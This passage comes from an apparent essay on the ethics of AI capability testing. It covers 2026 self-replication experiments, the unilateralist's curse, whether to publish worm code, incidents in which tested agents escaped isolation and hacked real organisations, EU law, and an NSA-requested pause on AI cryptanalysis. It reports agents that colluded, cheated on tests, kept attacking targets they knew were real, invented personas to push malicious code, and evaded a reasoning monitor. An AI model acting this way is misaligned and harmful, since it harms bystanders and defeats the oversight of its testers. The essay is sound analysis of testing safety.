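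The same report illustrates the possible scale with Kimwolf, a real criminal network that once controlled more than two million devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. Together, those devices would provide about as much computing power for running AI models as 40 high-end data-centre chips. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, a worm could grow from 15 devices to two million in about seven weeks. Such a network would have little computing power for its size but would be very hard to eradicate.

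### What a safer test would have missed

Testing each step separately is safer than letting an agent carry out the whole process, because nothing in a component test can spread. The additional risk of complete runs is justified only if researchers learned enough from them. The Palisade study offers some evidence on this, because Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got. The table covers the runs in which the three Claude models did not refuse.

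| Model | Runs | Took control of the target | Copied the weights | Started the new model | New model answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

The oldest model already broke in every time, so a test of hacking alone would have shown no progress. The second model would have scored nearly as high as the third on a test of copying weights, although the third finished the whole job about five times as often. Neither test would have shown this increase, which was the most important change.

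But the older models failed at fairly harmless steps. Researchers could have measured those steps by giving an agent permission to use an ordinary machine and asking it to install a model there. The Fudan experiment and Anthropic's hardware test both did something close to this. Such a test would probably have shown most of the increase from 6% to 81% without combining the installation with a break-in.

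Complete runs show how errors accumulate. In a component test, researchers prepare a clean starting point for each task, whereas in a complete run the agent has to work with the results of its own earlier steps. Air and colleagues also found that a copy could make further copies, which a worm must do to keep spreading and which no test of a single step can establish.

The researchers did not need machines on three continents to show this, however. They had already produced chains on an isolated network, and ran the international one to confirm that the result did not depend on that set-up. Four machines on a private network would have confirmed nearly as much. Using three continents made the demonstration more vivid, but a mistake could have affected strangers. That risk was not remote, since several capability tests reached real systems in 2026.

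Researchers can also make the copied model less dangerous. Claude installed Qwen, a model that could itself hack other machines. Installing a model of the same size without that skill would have tested the same ability. Anthropic's third experiment came closer to this design, since the stronger model stayed on the researchers' server and only a weaker one spread. Critics attacked the experiment for this reason. Safer demonstrations of replication are easier to dismiss, so researchers who want to convince sceptics will be tempted to remove the precautions.

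### What company policies did meanwhile

The case for testing also depends on whether anyone will act on the result. Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies that specify which model abilities call for stronger safeguards, and Air and colleagues describe how these policies changed. Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to require stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned it into a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and in 2026 it removed replication from the relevant thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company may release a model.

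The two companies gave replication less weight while measured ability to replicate was rising. Copying files is not dangerous in itself, and a company may reasonably prefer to set thresholds for hacking or automated research, since a replicating system could do little without those abilities. The companies may also have dropped a threshold because their models were about to cross it, and the sequence of changes fits both explanations.

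Anthropic's warning in October 2026 was consistent with its policy, because the policy covers the company's own models and the warning concerned small models that anyone can download. But this difference affects how researchers can justify further tests. A test whose result decides whether a company releases a model is useful even if the public never hears of it. If no decision inside the company depends on the result, most of the benefit has to come from telling other people, so the case for running the experiment depends on the case for publishing it.

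### When any group can act alone

Researchers in Shanghai, at Palisade, in Toronto and at Anthropic each decided for themselves, without needing the others' agreement, whether their experiments were worth the risk. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why such situations go wrong even when everyone means well. They imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the scientists think the discovery is too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows about it.

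Suppose that an experiment would in fact do more harm than good, and that five groups are able to run it. Each group assesses it carefully, but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one group runs the experiment. In general, if *n* groups each have a chance *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is

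1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 20 groups, the probability would be 88%. It rises even though no group has become more reckless, because the decision falls to whichever group has the most favourable opinion of the experiment, which is also the group most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

The curse also applies to vetoes. Suppose the experiment would do more good than harm, but each of five groups can veto it and has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 41%. Requiring everyone's consent therefore reduces the number of bad experiments but blocks too many good ones.

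Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies. The simplest is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, which may correct some of the mistakes. This is not always possible, because discussing a dangerous idea can spread it.

A group can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision matters only if every other group declines, so it should ask what it would conclude about the experiment if it knew they all had. Usually this means demanding stronger evidence before acting. To bring the overall risk in the example back to 10%, each group would have to reduce its own chance of error from 10% to about 2%.

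Another remedy is to defer to a common decision, such as a majority vote or the ruling of a regulator. If the five groups voted, a harmful experiment would go ahead only when at least three of them wrongly approved it. The chance of that is under 1%, and so is the chance that they would vote down a good experiment. Voting works less well if the groups all rely on the same misleading study, because then they are likely to be wrong together.

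The paper also raises a doubt about its own argument. Many advances that people now value began with someone who ignored the prevailing opinion, and it isn't clear that history would have gone better if everyone had conformed. This doubt has less force when research cannot be undone, because people can reject an unpopular theory after it is published but cannot take back a working worm once it has been released.

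For the same reason, the curse applies more strongly to releasing an experiment's code than to running the experiment. Five well-contained experiments each create a small risk and produce some knowledge. But if five groups hold the same dangerous code, a single release makes the other four groups' caution useless. This also weakens the replaceability argument. A researcher who says that somebody else will soon publish should first ask why nobody has. If other groups are withholding the same result because they consider it dangerous, that is evidence that she may be wrong.

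### Publishing a demonstration as a warning

Air and colleagues put their test machines, instructions and set-up scripts online, along with records of what the agents did. Pan and colleagues released the software that connected their models to tools. Guan and colleagues withheld their worm's code and left parts of its design out of the paper. All three groups wanted to warn people but evidently disagreed about what a warning needs to contain.

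Openness has advantages. Outsiders can check a surprising result only if they know how the researchers obtained it, so the Fudan team had good reason to complain that company evaluations were too vague to reproduce. Network defenders can also use records of an attack to learn what signs to look for.

The case for release is stronger when the material gives attackers little they do not already have. Palisade's agents ran mostly on standard software that anyone can download, and they attacked unusually weak machines, so a skilled criminal would gain little from the scripts. An unskilled one might gain more, because a working package saves a lot of trial and error. The models also refused some versions of the instructions and accepted others, so publishing the collected instructions would help an attacker more than publishing a success rate.

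Guan and colleagues tried to help defenders without helping attackers. They plan to release their test network and have described how they contained the worm, but researchers who want the worm itself will have to apply through the University of Toronto and be vetted. They informed the Canadian government before publication. While building the worm, they decided not to improve its ability to hide, because they could prove their point without doing so. This last precaution may be the most valuable, since it left no such improvement to leak.

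Their approach seems better than full release, though it has drawbacks. Outsiders have to take more on trust, and a university committee may favour applicants from institutions it knows. Still, critics do not always need the code, because a frank description of an experiment's limits can tell them much of what they would usually want the code for. Kurtzer could object to Anthropic's unlocked machines because Zhou and Freeman had said that they left them unlocked.

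A warning also has to be accurate. Palisade built a public simulator that shows how agents might spread if they were as effective in the real world as in its tests. But the machines in those tests had no defences, and the agents did not have to find them, so the simulator leaves out the main obstacles. Anthropic's headline about models "self-replicating without access to a datacenter" described a forecast, but the directing model in the experiment depended on a server. Exaggeration matters morally because the benefit of a warning is supposed to justify the risk of the demonstration. If experts conclude that researchers are exaggerating, much of that benefit is lost, while attackers still have access to the published material.

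The people warned by these experiments can do more about the danger than those warned by the face study. Gay people cannot change their faces, but network operators can repair flaws, manufacturers can stop selling devices that anyone can access, and developers can test whether a model can replicate before they release its weights. Most of them could act on a credible report without seeing the code. The main exception is people who build tools for detecting AI worms, and they are few enough to vet before they receive the code.

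Withholding the code may not be necessary for long. If small models improve as fast as Zhou and Freeman expect, an attacker will soon be able to ask a model to do what the code does. A delay would still give defenders time to prepare, so researchers could reasonably withhold the working parts of a demonstration for a fixed period and then reconsider.

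## Dangerous capability tests that broke into real systems

The researchers who studied replication attacked only machines they had set up for the purpose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests of how well they could hack. Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders. All three organisations had switched off safeguards to get an accurate measurement, and the other precautions they relied on proved too weak.

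### Why testers remove safeguards

Companies usually run a released model with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity. Like the model's own refusals, classifiers can hide what the model can do. Testers switch them off because attackers sometimes find ways around them, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without them.

A test can also understate a model's ability by allowing it too little computing power. Testers usually limit how much an agent may use, but a well-funded attacker would not keep to that limit. AISI found that raising the limit changes how capable models appear and how difficult a task they can solve.

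Companies use the results to decide how to treat a model. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model, because the model had done so well in early tests. OpenAI had placed earlier models in the category below, and it might have placed Astra there too if it had used a weaker test.

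AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models took over the network, called Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. AISI had reported the first success by any model on a much easier network as recently as April. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

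No security staff were defending the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, so a real company might be harder to break into. AISI also tested the models with their safeguards off, while the public uses Astra with them on. But if AISI had left the safeguards on, all three models might have scored close to zero, and defenders would have had no warning of how much had changed since the spring.

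### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI had meant the models to work without internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's network, got online, and searched for the answers to the exercises.

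OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also left messages for one another and divided up the work, although OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway, while a few refused to take part. The attack didn't improve their scores. Most of the agents already had answers that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the software would also check how they had found them.

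OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know about the messages. Staff repaired the affected system and the tests resumed. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not turned it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

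The company then locked away the research model that had done most of the damage and paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it gives models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

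### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. Each time, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the tests, had left the connection open.

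Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where 15 real systems ran it within about an hour, and then broke into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar accident at Irregular, in which OpenAI's models broke into a real website.

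In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also gave more detail about the harm, including that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its original explanation. In July it had called the incidents more an operational failure than a fault in the models, since Claude appeared to believe what its instructions said. On closer study, it concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also became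 less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic suspended its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It has since isolated its tests more strongly and set requirements for outside firms that run unreleased models without safeguards.

### The British institute's own incident

AISI's mistake was different. It gave its agents internet access on purpose but did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools and that the institute wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

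In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real-world harm, but admitted that several had come close. The agents acted this way partly because some of the instructions were faulty and led them to think that the exercise had no permitted solution, but they sometimes did so even with correct instructions.

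AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. By then OpenAI's disclosure was four days old. AISI says it had previously judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test, and it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

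### People who never agreed to take part

Hugging Face's staff and the software maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment, had no say in how it was run, and had no chance to protect themselves. This is the main moral objection to the tests. It does not depend on how much damage the agents did, since a less careful maintainer might have let them do more.

Testers can't be required to get consent from everyone they might affect, because an agent on the open internet could reach billions of people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a more workable standard, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Cars put pedestrians at risk, for example, but pedestrians also ride in cars and receive deliveries. Hugging Face similarly benefits when testers find out what criminals will soon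 be able to do. But it gains nothing when testers leave their monitoring off, which saves them time and effort while outsiders bear much of the added risk.

Someone can object to how OpenAI ran its tests and still want people to study whether AI can hack. Rules for research on human subjects similarly restrict how researchers may study a disease without forbidding them to study it. The Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential. Many countries now also require a committee to approve a study before it begins. Under American federal rules, review boards should not even count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks of the research.

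The comparison is imperfect because these committees mainly protect the people being studied, and most of the people at risk in 2026 were bystanders. In 2021 a leading Linux developer stopped accepting contributions from the University of Minnesota, partly because its researchers had sent Linux maintainers deliberately flawed code to see whether they would approve it. The university's review board had decided this was not research on human subjects. A board that reasoned this way would probably have approved AISI's test too.

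Biosafety committees are a closer model. The NIH guidelines that followed the Asilomar conference require American institutions doing recombinant DNA research to have such a committee, with at least two members from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. A similar committee for AI would have to approve types of test, because companies run too many tests to review individually. It could ask what the agents can reach, whether the exercise has a permitted solution, who is monitoring it, and who can stop it. Asking these questions would have exposed the weaknesses in AISI's plan. It might also have led someone to check Anthropic's internet connection, but it probably would not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's network.

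Prior review would slow research, and committee members would learn secrets that companies and governments want to protect. So far, most independent scrutiny has come after incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate theirs. Such investigations help prevent further accidents but cannot protect the people already affected.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

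Defenders can reply that the tests prevent much greater harm. If OpenAI had underestimated Astra and released it with weak safeguards, criminals might have used it to attack thousands of companies. This is a good argument for testing, but not for careless testing.

Suppose a test prevents 100 units of expected harm and exposes outsiders to 5. Running it is better than doing nothing by 95 units. But suppose better isolation would reduce the risk to outsiders to 1 unit, and the resulting delay would cause 2 units of harm. The isolated test has a net benefit of 97 units, so the testers should run that one. Comparing the careless test only with no test makes it look easier to justify than it is.

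Isolation can make a test less informative. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody can be sure what they would have done on the real internet. The accidents of 2026 provided evidence about how models behave there that safer tests had not. Anthropic admits that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe.

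Testers can recover some of this realism by asking for consent. Companies already hire security experts to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and some might let AI agents try too. The agents would face real computers whose owners had accepted the risk and could prepare for it. Even then, someone would have to keep the agents from moving on to other people's systems.

### Whether negligence is to blame

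It can also be argued that the fault lay in negligence and not in the research. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's failure to monitor is even harder to excuse. Testers have to remove classifiers that block attacks, because blocking lowers the score, but OpenAI could have left monitoring software on and still measured what its models could do.

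This reply is mostly right, and it supports limiting the methods of research rather than the topic. But it does not show that competent people can run such tests safely. Two leading companies, a specialist testing firm and a government institute all made serious mistakes within a few months. Estimates of the danger from AI tests should therefore draw on real accident records, as Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate did for enhanced flu viruses.

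Six runs out of 141,006 is only about one in 23,500, but at that rate a company that runs that many tests should expect several failures. AISI's proportion was far higher, at 10 out of 122. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the next model, which may be better at finding a way out. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment before its agents escaped from it.

### Learning what to guard against

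A more difficult problem is that testers need to know what a model can do to decide how securely to contain it, but they find out what it can do by testing it. Without tests, nobody would know what to guard against. Good's theorem doesn't resolve this, because it covers only free evidence, and Hugging Face bore part of the harm from gathering this evidence.

Testers can avoid much of the problem by working in stages. They can first test whether an agent can leave a container when there is nothing valuable outside it. AISI published a set of tests for this in March 2026. Testers can also take warnings from earlier tests seriously. On 21 July, a week before it discovered its own incident, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cybersecurity tests. Knowing this, AISI should not have relied on agents to respect limits it had never stated.

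Simulations can answer some questions about behaviour too. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on shared software more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The tests were simulated, so no real maintainer had to catch the malicious code.

### When to forgo a test

No one can guarantee that a capable agent will stay contained, so requiring certainty would end this kind of testing. It makes more sense to ask whether the containment is strong enough for the damage the agent could do if it got out. The Asilomar scientists applied a similar principle to recombinant DNA.

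Several barriers are better than one, but only if they fail for different reasons. If an agent has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past its isolation and a 1 in 20 chance of getting past a monitor, the chance that it gets past both is 1 in 2,000, provided the two failures are independent, which they may not be with AI agents. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. At least one barrier should therefore be something a model's arguments can't affect, such as a computer with no network connection.

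Testers should forgo a test if an escape is still realistically possible after these precautions and could do serious, lasting harm to outsiders. They may still be able to make the decision the test was meant to inform by assuming that the model is dangerous. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it began strengthening its safeguards partly because of Astra's abilities, although it had not established that Astra had reached the Critical level. This approach has drawbacks, because a harmless model may stay unavailable for months and defenders learn less about what attackers will soon be able to do.

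A company that promises not to run a test should also commit to keeping the model restricted, because skipping the test is no safer if the company then releases the model untested.

Fewer outside tests can also leave the public with less reliable information, even if the company runs its own. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 was one of the two newer models that still behaved harmfully in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated trials. Whatever the reason, AISI could not check the company's conclusions before customers began using the model.

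### The dispute over European law

The incidents have also raised the question of whether the European Union's AI Act covers such tests. *Article 2* of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service, but the exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions". The dispute is over tests that reach the real world by accident. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check that a system meets the rules, which describes a planned trial much better than an escape.

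A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI might rely on it, since it never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act applies to systems used only inside a company. Pistillo (2025) considers the question open in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, while Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks there is a case that the Act applies as soon as a company deploys a system internally.

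The European Commission told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He thinks the law would need updating if the exemption is broad. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk non-profit, argued that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

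Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act for the most powerful models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

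Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. To make that case, the Commission would have to show that a company's duty to assess the risks of its models extends to its own experiments, which some legal experts doubt. It would not have to show that the tests were real-world trials.

Uuk's position fits the purpose of the exemption, although the wording seems to favour the companies. Exempting research from product rules makes sense while the research affects only the people doing it, but not once an agent attacks someone else. Even exempt research must comply with other EU law under Article 2, including rules on hacking and personal data.

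Heavy fines could also discourage companies from looking for accidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and at least two of its victims might never have learned of the attacks if it had kept quiet. A regulator that wants companies to report incidents should therefore punish them more severely for failing to take precautions or concealing accidents than for accidents they find and report themselves.

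## The 2026 pause in AI research on breaking encryption

Testers can isolate an AI agent to keep it from attacking outsiders, but anyone who reads about a dangerous discovery it makes can still remember it and share it. AI companies faced this problem in 2026, when unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and breaks other people's codes, reportedly asked the companies to stop looking for more.

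### What the codes rely on

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to scramble a message and keeps a private key that unscrambles it, so strangers can communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret. Working out the private key from the public one means solving a mathematical problem that seems extremely hard. RSA, one of the two main systems, relies on the difficulty of finding which two huge prime numbers someone has multiplied together. The other relies on a problem about points on elliptic curves. But nobody has proved that either problem is hard, as Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, three months before the government did. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. No such computer exists yet, but governments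 and companies are already switching to post-quantum codes, which use problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. Many of these problems concern lattices, which Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, compares to points on graph paper with hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

### Findings that the companies confirmed

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal agencies were the first to announce that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone else to do the same. According to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography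 Advisory* (2026), British officials also confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the post-quantum standards set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for civilian encryption standards. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum codes by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

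### Reports of a pause

The companies' statement did not mention a pause. Most of what the public knows about one comes from journalists whose sources are unnamed.

On 30 November, two days before the government's warning, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break encryption. On 3 December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request.

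Two more reports appeared on 6 December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote for Axios that the government and the companies had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He reported that the administration had asked them to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them had.

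Two unnamed people gave Reuters a more definite account, which appears in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). They said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this research at the NSA's request. By their account, Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Under rules they said the NSA had proposed to the companies, people in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on encryption, commercial users of AI would be less able to search for weaknesses, and the NSA would get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements. The government has rarely used security clearances to restrict theoretical science, as Constantin (2026) points out in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

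A pause of some kind very probably happened, because several news organisations reported it and none of the companies denied it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming it when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided that it gets to determine "who sees what when". The dates, the scope of the pause and the proposed clearances are less certain.

### Two sets of results that people confused

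The companies have not named the codes in which they found weaknesses, so outsiders have had to guess from clues. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both at risk. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several other guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the codes singled out in the NSA's guidance that the secret finding may be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves was "broken", though he warned that cryptographers don't use that word as most people do. Rob Joyce, who used to work at the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the guidance.

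Valsorda's inference may be wrong, but it shows how hard it is to warn people about a flaw without revealing part of it. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, advice it could not have given without naming them.

Many people also confused the secret findings with research that Anthropic had published on 30 November. That research used AI to study lattices and produced a new quantum attack on certain lattices with a regular structure. The attack would require an astronomically powerful quantum computer, and the research did not improve known attacks by ordinary computers on the main lattice codes. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. The published results concern codes that people are adopting and pose no present danger. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the secret weaknesses,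 which are in codes that people already use, have nothing to do with these papers.

### Goldwasser's distinction

Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to put cryptography on a rigorous mathematical footing. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) responded to the warnings on 4 December. She accepts that researchers who find a flaw in a working code should take care over how they disclose it, especially when others need time to repair the damage. She also welcomes closer cooperation between AI companies and security agencies. But she thinks caution about disclosing discoveries is very different from slowing discovery down, which would be a mistake because nobody can keep mathematics within one country or a few companies, and because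 scrutiny makes codes strong.

Scrutiny matters because nobody can prove that the codes in common use are secure. The best evidence is that capable people have tried hard to break them and failed. Suppose that a new code has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a thorough search would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If researchers search and find nothing, the chance that the code is flawed falls to

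(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If nobody looks for a way to break a code, the chance that one exists stays at 10%, no matter how many years pass without an attack. A ban on trying to break codes would therefore leave people with less reason to trust them.

The case of HAWK supports Goldwasser. HAWK was a post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and NIST was considering it as a standard. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in it in about 60 hours, working largely alone, after experts had examined the scheme for two years. On the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work of recovering a secret key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme. NIST had not yet adopted it as a standard, so nobody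 had to replace it.

A pause that covered post-quantum codes would prevent discoveries like this one just as the government is asking people to rely on those codes. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, found the NSA's advice surprising because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. Exempting post-quantum codes from the pause would help, but would be hard to do cleanly. Altman pointed out that designers of new codes have to look for attacks on them, and those attacks can probably be used against older codes in many ways.

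Goldwasser's article discloses her business interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with data while it stays encrypted. Most homomorphic encryption relies on lattices, so she has a commercial reason to reassure people about Anthropic's published results. But NIST reached a similar conclusion about those results, and her distinction between disclosure and discovery does not depend on whether lattices are safe. Blaze (2026), another cryptographer, made much the same argument on the day the lattice papers came out. He wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" and that cryptography improves because people make inconvenient discoveries.

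Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Goldwasser's point in their joint statement, saying that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If they had paused their own research, they were agreeing with an argument against the pause. They may have thought the pause was a mistake but felt unable to refuse it, or they may have expected it to be short.

### Why someone might stop looking anyway

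Goldwasser's distinction works only if researchers can keep a discovery secret until they decide to disclose it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A mathematical attack can be much easier to steal than a model, since its central idea might fit on a page. Other mathematicians can learn where to look even from a rumour that such an attack exists.

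Pausing the research prevents this kind of theft, but it may not prevent the outcome officials fear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, objects that the companies are still training stronger models, which thieves could steal and use to look for the same flaws, and that the companies put far more effort into improving their models than into breaking codes. He is right that a pause on encryption research alone leaves much of the danger. But a finished attack is more useful to a thief than a model that might find one, because using the model takes a lot of computing power and some expertise.

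Replacing an encryption method is also slow. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that an executive order in June shortened federal agencies' deadlines but still gave them until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange encryption keys, and until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures. A flaw that leaked today could remain useful to criminals for years. But Soghoian fears that a hurried change, without years of planning and testing, could take important systems down.

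Replacing a weak encryption method does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. The White House warned in its June order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, that adversaries may be collecting encrypted data now to read later. Some information, such as medical records and the names of informants, may need to stay secret for decades. This makes a leak worse, but it is also a reason to learn about a flaw early, because adversaries can store more messages every month that a weak method stays in use.

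### How much a head start is worth

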